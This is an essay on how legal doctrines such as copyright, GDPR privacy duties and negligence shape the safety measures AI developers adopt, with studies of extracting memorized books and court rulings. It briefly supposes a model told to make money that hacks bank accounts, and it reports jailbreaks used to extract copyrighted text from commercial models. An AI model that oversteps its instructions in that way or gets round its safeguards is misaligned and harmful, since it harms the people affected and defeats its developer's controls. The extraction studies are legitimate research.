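# How the choice of legal doctrine shapes which AI safety properties firms build

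## How a legal claim reaches an engineering decision

The United States has little regulation written specifically for artificial intelligence (AI), though a few states have recently passed statutes on chatbots and the most powerful models. The rest of the legal pressure on AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google comes mostly from lawsuits under older, more general law. The five most important doctrines are copyright, privacy, product liability, consumer protection and negligence. A doctrine is a set of legal rules that determines what a plaintiff (the party who sues) must prove and what the court can then order.

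A copyright claim depends on a copy, a privacy claim on personal data, a product liability claim on a defect, a consumer protection claim on a misleading statement, and a negligence claim on a lack of care. A developer that wants to avoid a lawsuit will try to keep the relevant condition from occurring. But stopping a model from reciting a novel takes very different engineering from stopping it from helping someone build a weapon. So the doctrine that plaintiffs choose, and that judges accept, affects which safeguards developers build.

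When a company faces a legal claim, its general counsel, or chief lawyer, estimates how much it might owe and which changes would reduce that amount. The leadership then decides whether those changes are worth engineers' time. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan describes a general counsel who tells the leadership that good testing and safeguards will give the company some protection from ruin. The counsel can say this only where the law excuses a careful firm. If a firm must pay however careful it was, Ramakrishnan expects lawyers to have less influence relative to businesspeople and programmers.

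### The five doctrines

Copyright protects texts, images, music and other creative works. Under the U.S. Copyright Act's chapter *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, the copyright owner, often an author or a publisher, may sue whoever infringes it. Instead of proving and recovering a financial loss, the owner can elect statutory damages, which the court normally sets between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The court can also grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and can order the destruction of infringing copies. Fair use, a defense that permits some unlicensed copying, is central to many suits over AI training.

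The broadest privacy statute is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its *General provisions* define personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so a name in a training set counts, and location data or an online username may count too. Under Article 79, people who think a company has handled their data unlawfully can go to court even if they have suffered no damage. To get money they must have suffered damage, although "non-material" damage such as distress can be enough; the UK GDPR's *Right to compensation and liability* has the same rule. Regulators have stronger powers. They can order a company to erase data or stop processing it altogether, and a company that defies such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The United States has no general federal counterpart,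 so plaintiffs there rely on narrower federal and state statutes.

Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products. Under the standard American summary of the rule, quoted in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024), the defect can lie in a product's manufacture, its design, or its instructions and warnings. For an AI model, the issue is usually design, because a manufacturing defect is a flaw in a single item, while a model's flaws run through the whole product line. The injured person, or the family of someone who died, may sue and must prove both the injury and its link to the defect. The usual remedy is money. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a product, since according to Ramakrishnan no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

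The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer of consumer protection law. The U.S. Code's title *Commerce and Trade* outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." In an overview of its powers, the FTC (2025) calls a practice deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The word "likely" lets the agency act before anyone is harmed. It can order a company to stop, ask a court for an injunction, seek penalties from a company that breaks a final order and, in some cases, seek redress for consumers. State officials and private plaintiffs can bring similar claims under many state laws.

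Negligence, the most general of the five, is a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue) that covers almost any risky activity. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have no contract with it and have never used its model. The plaintiff must prove that they were injured and that a lack of care caused the injury. The injury is normally to a person or to property, because the duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional loss. Courts award compensation, plus punitive damages (extra money meant as punishment) if the conduct was outrageous or reckless. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

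The same events can support several of these claims. In *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, filed in Los Angeles in November 2025, the parents of a 23-year-old man who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), counts nine causes of action, including product liability, negligence and unfair competition, a form of consumer protection claim. The claims concern the same conversations but different missing safeguards. For the design defect, the parents point to safer alternatives, such as a chatbot that actually ends conversations about self-harm and escalates a crisis. For the failure to warn, they say OpenAI should have told users about the danger of psychological dependency. For unfair competition, they say the company used clinical-sounding empathy and open-ended prompts to offer what was in effect psychotherapy without a license.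 A developer worried mainly about that last claim might tone down the empathy and leave the crisis features unchanged.

### Mitigations, safety properties and alignment

A safety property is a lasting feature of a model or system that makes some harm less likely. A mitigation is a technical or organizational step that a developer takes to give the system such a property. A mitigation can fail to produce the property. For example, the Shamblin complaint alleges that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation over to a human, and that no human took over. If that is true, OpenAI had installed a mitigation, but the system still lacked the property.

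A mitigation can also reduce a firm's legal liability while making its product worse. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) uses the example of defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A developer cannot predict everything its model might output about a person, so if it is liable for defamatory statements, it might build a system that only praises people or avoids mentioning them at all.

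An alignment-relevant harm is a harm, or a risk of one, that arises because a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer and users did not intend. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a model to make money, and the model does so by hacking into bank accounts. The user did not ask for that and the developer did not train for it. If a criminal asks for a computer worm and the model writes one, that is misuse, because the model did what its user wanted.

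### What a mitigation is worth

Economists who study accidents have a compact way to predict which precautions a firm will take. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes a firm that cares only about its average costs. It spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. An accident does harm *h*. The victims sue successfully with probability *q*, and the firm can pay no more than its assets, *y*. The firm therefore chooses *x* to make this total as small as possible:

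*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

Society would want the firm to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*, which counts the whole harm whether or not anybody sues. For a single mitigation with a fixed price, the comparison reduces to two products:

- Value to the firm = fall in the probability of harm × chance of being held liable × sum payable
- Value to society = fall in the probability of harm × whole harm

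The firm buys the mitigation if its value to the firm exceeds its cost, but society gains if its value to society exceeds that cost. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a mitigation that meets the second test "cost-justified."

A hypothetical developer with $5 billion in assets is considering two mitigations, each costing $10 million. The first is an output filter, software that checks a model's answer and blocks or changes it before the user sees it. In this example, the filter catches dangerous advice about drug doses. The second is stronger containment for the company's test environment, so that a computer worm written during testing cannot escape onto the internet.

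| | Output filter | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Harm if the accident happens | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Fall in probability | 5 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Chance of being held liable | 80% | 2% |
| Sum payable | $400 million | $5 billion |
| Value to the firm | $16 million | $1 million |
| Value to society | $20 million | $100 million |

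The firm builds the filter but does not build the containment, although containment is worth five times as much to society. In Shavell's model, a firm under liability takes the care that would be ideal for a smaller accident, one whose harm equals *q* times the sum payable. That figure is $320 million for the drug advice, which causes $400 million of harm, and $100 million for the worm, which causes $10 billion. The firm therefore treats the worm as less than a third as serious as the drug advice.

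In this example, the firm's weak incentive to build containment comes more from the low chance of liability than from its limited assets. Even if the company had unlimited money, containment would be worth only $2 million to it. If the chance of liability rose from 2% to 20%, containment would break even with the same $5 billion to pay from. This is probably the usual pattern for wealthy developers, since insolvency limits their liability only in large catastrophes (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025).

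The choice of doctrine has much of its effect by changing the chance that a firm is held liable. Shavell notes that a firm may escape suit if the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. A publisher who finds a chapter of its own book in a chatbot's answer faces neither problem. But someone whose bank password a criminal stole using a model may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe. Doctrine also affects the sum payable, which need not equal the harm. If a developer infringes the copyright in 100,000 works, statutory damages at the ordinary minimum come to $75 million, even if the owners lost almost nothing. The firm may then spend more on preventing copies than the harm would justify.

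Firms can also profit by directly lowering their chance of being held liable. Suppose the drug-advice accident had a 10% chance of happening before anyone built the filter. The firm's expected liability is 10% × 80% × $400 million, or $32 million. A warning screen that users ignore does nothing for society, but if it halves the chance that a court holds the firm liable, it saves the firm $16 million, as much as the filter does. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* raises this concern about negligence law, under which developers might invest in boilerplate warnings instead of accuracy. Ayres and Balkin answer that a warning should not excuse careless design, which is also the ordinary rule in product liability. How well such warnings protect firms therefore depends on how firmly courts apply that rule. Real care can also lower the chance of liability, because a firm that meets the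 standard of care owes nothing in negligence. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that this strengthens the incentive to take care for firms that could not pay damages in full.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only payments to plaintiffs, but firms also fear other consequences of a lawsuit, such as damage to their reputation. Ramakrishnan quotes a review of the evidence, which reports that several empirical studies found that reputational harm from litigation deters companies more effectively than the money they lose. Those studies concern companies in general, so the size of the effect for AI developers is a guess.

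Much of the bad publicity from a lawsuit comes from discovery, when each side can demand the other's internal documents. Emails about a rushed launch can embarrass a company and support punitive damages, which increase the amount it must pay. The prospect of punitive damages may also make a company wary of running tests that produce such documents.

Injunctions do not fit the formula well either. If a court orders a developer to withdraw a model or destroy a dataset, the firm loses revenue and has to pay for rebuilding, and neither amount is tied to the plaintiff's injury. A small claim with a credible threat of an injunction can therefore lead a firm to assign more engineers to the problem than a large claim for money would. Copyright, privacy and consumer protection law all allow orders of this kind.

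*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which more liability can reduce safety spending, contrary to what the formula implies. In this market, an AI provider and the companies that build on its model bargain over fees and safety. Extra liability for the provider directly raises safety investment, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which leaves less to invest. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the safety-related costs.

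Lastly, some people inside these companies want their systems to be safe whatever a court might do, and they may get the containment built even though its value under the formula is only a tenth of its cost. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be a mistake to model the leading developers as driven entirely by narrow self-interest, or to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

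## Copyright and the suppression of memorized text

A developer that trains a language model on a novel may infringe the novel's copyright at three points: when it copies the text into a training set, when the finished model contains so much of the text that the model is itself a copy, and when the model outputs passages to a user. A court can excuse one of these and find another infringing, and addressing each requires different engineering.

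| Possible infringement | Mitigation | Does an output filter help? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the work in order to train | A license, or a lawfully bought copy | Indirectly, by supporting a fair use defense |
| A model that contains the work | Removing duplicates from the training data, other training changes, unlearning | No |
| An answer that reproduces the work | An output filter, or training the model to refuse | Yes |

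The second and third rows both depend on memorization, in which a model stores training text and can later reproduce it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Models can also memorize phone numbers and email addresses, as *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) points out, so memorization matters to privacy law too.

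### How researchers measure memorization

A model's weights are billions of numbers, so researchers can't find a memorized novel by reading them. Instead, they give the model a passage and check whether it continues with the author's exact words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, a property of the model, from extraction, a property of its output. A long enough verbatim match is overwhelming evidence of memorization. The usual minimum is 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 37 words. Failing to extract a passage proves much less, because a different prompt might have worked.

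Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights are public. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles. The researchers drew half of them at random and chose the rest, which included bestsellers and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time. At each stop they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly:

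*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each factor is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, given everything before it. The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would complete the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand tries.

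To check whether the threshold was too generous, the researchers ran the same test on books that came out after the models were trained. In one such novel, every passage apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability below a trillionth of the threshold. Lucky guesses are therefore not a serious worry. The method is more likely to miss memorized text. With 50-token prompts, the researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but with 800-token prompts the figure rose to nearly 80%.

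Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Passages it would complete correctly at least half the time made up 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those it would complete correctly at least one time in a hundred made up 91%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, the corresponding figures were 0.1% and 0.4%. The researchers also got the model to generate a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of the Harry Potter book, starting from its first few words.

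Both sides in a lawsuit can cite the evidence on memorization. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, which fits the usual defense that memorization is a rare bug. But copyright law deals with particular works, so this average is irrelevant to a claim by J.K. Rowling's publisher.

The results also suggest that developers have some control over memorization. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B and was also trained on Books3, yet at the one-in-a-hundred threshold it yielded 25% of the same Harry Potter book, compared with 91% for Llama 3.1 70B. Repetition in the training data is one known cause of memorization. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same much-quoted passages of *Beloved*, which appear on many websites. Removing duplicates therefore reduces memorization but does not eliminate it, because models also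 reproduce rare or highly distinctive text.

### What a filter leaves in the model

Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to refuse requests for protected text and filter its inputs and outputs. An output filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the text can still come out if the filter misses it or if someone runs the model without the filter.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested how well such safeguards worked on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. For two of the models they first needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

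| Model | Share of book extracted | Jailbreak needed? | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and reported the runs that worked best, so the table does not rank the companies. Most of their attempts on other books yielded 10% or less, and all four models are now well out of date. The GPT-4.1 result is the most useful for understanding safeguards. The model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, but a more intensive attempt extracted more, which shows that it had memorized more than it produced before refusing.

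Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. The released version of GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of 81 books. After further training on material that excluded the test books, the models in the study reproduced single passages of more than 460 words. Those passages are very hard to explain unless the models had already stored them.

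The paper's headline claim, that models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. Cooper objects that the figure counts matches as short as five words, that the prompts may have revealed some of the wording, and that the researchers never ran the same test on books the models could not have seen. A breakdown in the revised paper partly supports the objection about short matches. In the larger of its two sets of tests, 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more. A few books still had extensive long matches. In GPT-4o, runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. The dispute matters in practice because plaintiffs and would-be plaintiffs had already approached Cooper about citing the paper in court.

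A filter that detects text from a copyrighted book may itself need a copy of the book to compare against. Gemini's refusals sometimes included the name of the book and the position of the passage in it. Liu and colleagues infer from this that Google keeps copies for filtering. In the cases discussed here, no court has had to decide whether such copies are lawful.

Removing memorized text from a model is harder than blocking it in the outputs. Retraining on cleaner data is expensive. Editing the weights of a trained model is cheaper, but *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the edits can change unrelated behavior. A filter costs less, and the developer can adjust it without changing the model. If a company can be held liable only for outputs, it will almost certainly choose the filter.

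### What American courts have rewarded

So far, American rulings have mostly made the filter the sensible choice. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, three authors challenged Anthropic's use of their books to train Claude in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge William Alsup assumed that the models had memorized the books almost verbatim, but he held in June 2025 that the training was fair use because its purpose was "transformative", meaning that the models learned from the books to write something different. He wrote that if training reasonably required copies inside the model, those copies served the same purpose.

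Alsup emphasized that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users "to ensure that no infringing output ever reached the users." He compared this to the limits Google Books sets on how much of a book one person can see. He said that if the outputs had infringed, the authors "would have a different case." Wiggin and Dana, a law firm, notes that the authors did not challenge what the model produced before filtering, so he did not rule on it.

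The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) advised developers to "implement robust output filtering and monitoring," since the absence of infringing outputs had been central to the decision. The judge's reasoning thus led directly to legal advice to build a particular kind of software.

The factual premise looks weaker than it did in June 2025. Within three months, Ahmed and colleagues had extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter book from a Claude model that was on sale when Alsup ruled. They needed a jailbreak and about $120, though, so their experiment does not show that ordinary users ever received infringing text. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the case against a developer is strong if simple prompts produce a protected text, and weaker if a user runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to get one copy. Such a rule would encourage developers to make extraction laborious without making it impossible.

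Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to the law firm Finnegan, he found that Llama would not produce more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even when someone manipulated it. A fuller record might have shown more memorization. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff, when given long enough prompts. The tests checked for passages of about 37 words, so the results do not strictly contradict the 50-word finding, but they make it less reassuring.

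Chhabria's ruling is deliberately narrow. It stands only for the proposition that the plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments" and failed to build the right record, as quoted in Publishers Weekly. He was more interested in market dilution, the idea that a model trained on novels can flood the market with competing novels that don't copy anyone's sentences. An output filter is useless against that claim because there is no protected text to block. If other courts accept market dilution, developers will have less reason to invest in filters and more reason to buy licenses. Alsup rejected the theory, according to Fenwick's comparison of the two rulings. Chhabria's decision also left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

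The US Copyright Office gave filters further support in May 2025, in a prepublication report on generative AI training. One of the factors in fair use is how much of a work the defendant used. The Office wrote that this factor weighs less heavily against a developer whose guardrails prevent infringing outputs. The report does not bind judges, and it does not specify how good a guardrail must be. Liu and colleagues argue that the standard may rise as extraction methods improve, so a safeguard found adequate in one ruling could be found inadequate in a later one. A developer would then have to keep testing and repairing the filter for as long as it sold the model.

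*Concord v. Anthropic* has already produced a duty to suppress some memorized text. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics. In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved a stipulation, an agreement between the parties that the court can enforce. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics, to investigate when the publishers report a failure, and to apply the guardrails to future models, which a company could ordinarily release without them. The agreement covers only outputs. In March 2025 Lee declined to stop Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case continued, and in January 2026 the publishers filed a second suit, over piracy.

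*New York Times v. OpenAI* involves the situation that Alsup set aside. The newspaper's complaint of December 2023 included many examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI answered that the Times had used deceptive prompts and needed a great many attempts. In 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main infringement claims to go forward, and in January 2026 he upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. These logs could show how often ordinary users receive protected text, which laboratory extraction cannot measure. In one suicide case, the parents cite the filters built for such copyright disputes, arguing that since ChatGPT blocks copyrighted material, OpenAI could have made it block talk of self-harm.

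### Munich and London on the model itself

European courts have had to decide whether a model is itself a copy, a question Alsup could mostly avoid. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled that it is. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known authors, which ChatGPT recited in large part in response to simple queries. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the court found that both the model and its answers reproduced the lyrics. European law has an exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. The court applied it to assembling the training data but not to training that leaves the lyrics in the model.

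The court also held OpenAI responsible rather than its users, because the company had chosen the training data and designed the model, and the prompts were simple. It awarded damages and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it also ordered the company to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. An appeal is pending.

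The same court extended its reasoning to music in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the judges inferred memorization from the similarity between Suno's outputs and six well-known songs. GEMA had entered identical prompts between four and 176 times, depending on the song, but the court still considered the prompts simple. The judgment is not final.

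The High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, one week before the first Munich decision. Getty, a photo agency, had sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its copyright claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts at issue. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim because the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained." Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025.

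The two courts may disagree less about law than about facts. The Munich judges saw lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. Smith's case involved an image model, and Getty had dropped its copyright claim about the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues think she might well have decided differently if there had been evidence that the weights retained copies. The law blog TechnoLlama objects to the Munich court's talk of "storage" because copyright gives authors control over reproduction, not memorization. But it accepts that a model's ability to reproduce a work is what ultimately matters, and under that test Harry Potter would be a legal problem for Llama 3.1 70B in either court.

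The two rulings still have different consequences for engineers. Under the London ruling, a company can distribute a model in Britain that it trained abroad, provided the model does not store protected works. Smith did not hold that a model containing memorized works would be lawful, so developers of language models have some reason to measure and reduce memorization there too. Blocking prompts was enough to end Getty's copyright claim about outputs, but it might not be a defense if a claimant proved that the weights contained a copy. Under the Munich ruling, the model on the server still infringes even if the company blocks the lyrics, so the company has a reason to remove duplicates, measure memorization before release, unlearn particular works or pay GEMA for a license. Because the order covers infrastructure in Germany, the company could also move its servers out of the country without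 changing the model.

A good filter would still give a developer some protection under the Munich court's reasoning, because the court inferred what the models contained from their outputs. A plaintiff who cannot get a chatbot to output a verse will struggle to prove that the model contains it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, lack this protection because outsiders can examine the weights and run them without any filter. Cooper and colleagues conservatively estimate that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. If the model is a copy of Harry Potter, Meta may have distributed a million copies of the book. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but the Munich court's reasoning would do so.

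The European Union's highest court may not settle the matter soon. *Like Company v. Google*, its first case on generative AI, concerns news articles and the Gemini chatbot. In November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinion advises the judges but does not bind them, recommended that they decline to answer the questions about training. One reason, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), was that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar still discusses training in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) and takes the view that it involves reproducing the works.

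On the questions he thought the court should answer, Szpunar concluded that a chatbot can in certain circumstances infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves articles from the web and reuses them in its answers. Because the protected text comes from a website and need not be in the model, it would help to limit retrieval or how closely an answer may follow the article, but not to remove duplicates from the training data or use unlearning.

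### The price of a copy

The largest payment so far was over piracy, not memorization. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books, but it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup held that the purchased books were lawful and the pirated library was not. He wrote that Anthropic's buying a copy later "will not absolve it of liability for the theft," though it might reduce the damages (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

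Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covers roughly 480,000 works at about $3,000 each, four times the ordinary statutory minimum of $750. Statutory damages for those works would have totaled about $360 million at the minimum and about $72 billion at the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement. The size of that maximum helps explain why Anthropic settled even though it had just won on training. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy any model, and the settlement does not release claims about outputs.

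The settlement gives developers a very strong reason to buy their books, since a used paperback costs only a few dollars. But they have no reason under the settlement to change how they train, because a model can memorize a purchased book as easily as a pirated one. Judge Chhabria did not think piracy defeated Meta's fair use defense, but few general counsels would rely on getting a judge more lenient about piracy than Alsup.

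Class actions are part of the reason that piracy costs developers more than memorization. To sue as a class, authors must show that their claims raise common questions. A list of pirated files can help them do so, because Anthropic downloaded every book on the list in much the same way. Memorization varies from one book to the next, even between books by the same author, and Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are ill-suited to claims about it. Those claims therefore suit plaintiffs who own famous works or large catalogs and can afford to do their own testing, such as GEMA, the music publishers and the New York Times. A developer that wants to reduce its legal risk will suppress hit songs and bestsellers first. This incentive is reasonably well directed, because those works also account for much of the memorization.

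### Does copyright push developers toward biased data?

The law professor Amanda Levendowski argued in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018) that the fear of lawsuits changes what models learn. Developers who want to avoid claims turn to what she calls biased, low-friction data, meaning material that is easy to get and legally safe. Much of it is old enough to be out of copyright, so it reflects the views of the people who could get published a century ago. Wikipedia is also free to reuse, but most of its editors are men. Researchers widely used emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, because they were public and nobody was likely to sue over them. Levendowski proposes relying on fair use, which would let developers train on a broader range of works.

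Contrary to what Levendowski's argument predicts, the best-funded developers, including Anthropic and Meta, took books from pirate libraries when they wanted good modern prose and left the legal questions for later. *Bartz* has since partly provided the remedy she proposed, because its reasoning makes it fairly safe to train on any book a developer can buy. But Anthropic spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning millions of books. University groups and small companies can't afford to do the same, so they may still depend on whatever is free. Levendowski anticipated that copyright would favor large incumbents in this way.

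Another reply is that copyrighted text is biased too. Levendowski herself discusses Google's word2vec, a system that represents words as numbers, which learned stereotypes about men's and women's jobs from news articles. Wider access lets developers choose a better balance of sources, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

Her argument is probably stronger in Germany now than in the United States. If it is unlawful to host a model there that has memorized a protected song, the cheapest response for a developer without a license may be to leave recent German lyrics out of the training data. This would reduce the developer's legal risk, but the model would be less able to answer questions about modern German music.

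## Privacy law and the removal of personal data

Copyright protects an author's wording, so a chatbot that paraphrases a newspaper article usually avoids infringement. But paraphrasing does not protect the privacy of the people in the article. If the article describes a schoolteacher's treatment for alcoholism, the teacher loses as much privacy from a paraphrase as from a verbatim copy.

The GDPR protects personal data in any wording, even if the information is false. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is where Europe's national privacy regulators agree on common positions. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) counts inaccurate details that a model infers statistically as personal data. A chatbot can therefore produce personal data that nobody wrote down. Tests for memorization look for long exact matches, so they miss personal data that is paraphrased or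 invented. Output filters that compare answers with protected text miss it too.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. A developer would therefore like to argue that a trained model is only a file of numbers and contains nobody's data. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule. In its view, regulators should treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data:

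- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that someone would obtain the data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident

When judging whether a model is anonymous, regulators should consider every means of identifying people that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A model could therefore lose its anonymity when researchers find a better attack. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download. Some models, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, cannot qualify as anonymous.

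The EDPB points out that an output filter helps with queries but may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. The developer also needs evidence from simulated attacks, such as membership inference, an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Passing such a test shows resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. If the documentation doesn't allow a regulator to confirm that the protections work, the regulator can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, without proving that the model leaks anything.

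Developers have a large incentive to make their models anonymous. If a developer trains a model on unlawfully obtained data and then anonymizes the model, the European Data Protection Board holds that the earlier violation should not affect the model's later operation. If the model still contains personal data, regulators can order the developer to erase some or all of the dataset, or the model itself, as long as the order is proportionate.

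A general-purpose chatbot probably could not pass this test, since people expect it to know facts about real people, such as who the prime minister is. Most developers will have to justify their processing instead, usually by claiming a "legitimate interest." They must show that the interest is lawful and real, that they need the personal data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Safeguards can help meet the last requirement, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's examples include replacing real names with fake ones, waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object, and letting people report memorized data so that the developer can try to make the model unlearn it.

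### Matching the duties to the mitigations

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a company erase their data, with exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression and legal claims. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. It also requires data minimization, which means using no more personal data than is necessary for the purpose.

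| Mitigation | Duty it serves best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Minimization | Misses personal details that don't look like identifiers |
| Differential privacy | Anonymity | Makes the model less capable |
| Unlearning | Erasure | Often hides data without removing it |
| Blocking answers about a person | Erasure and accuracy, in outputs only | Leaves the model unchanged |

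A joint Canadian investigation of OpenAI shows how a developer chooses among these options. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now retired. The federal regulator and three provincial ones found that OpenAI had collected far too much personal information from the public internet, including discussion forums and children's posts. During the investigation, OpenAI built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details before training. The regulators expect the tool to reduce the problem significantly. They also found that OpenAI's earlier categories of "sensitive or private information" were narrower than the law's, which can cover a rumor about someone. The tool will probably have much more trouble detecting rumors than phone numbers.

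OpenAI told the same regulators that making a model unlearn one person's data was not currently feasible. When someone asks for deletion, the company uses a blocklist to keep the person's verified details out of ChatGPT's answers and filters those details out of future training runs. It takes these steps only if it can verify that the information belongs to the person asking, which is often impossible when that person has a common name.

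### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Let *M* be a randomized training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

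Here exp(ε) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε (epsilon). A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the record could have no effect, and the model could learn nothing from anyone's data.

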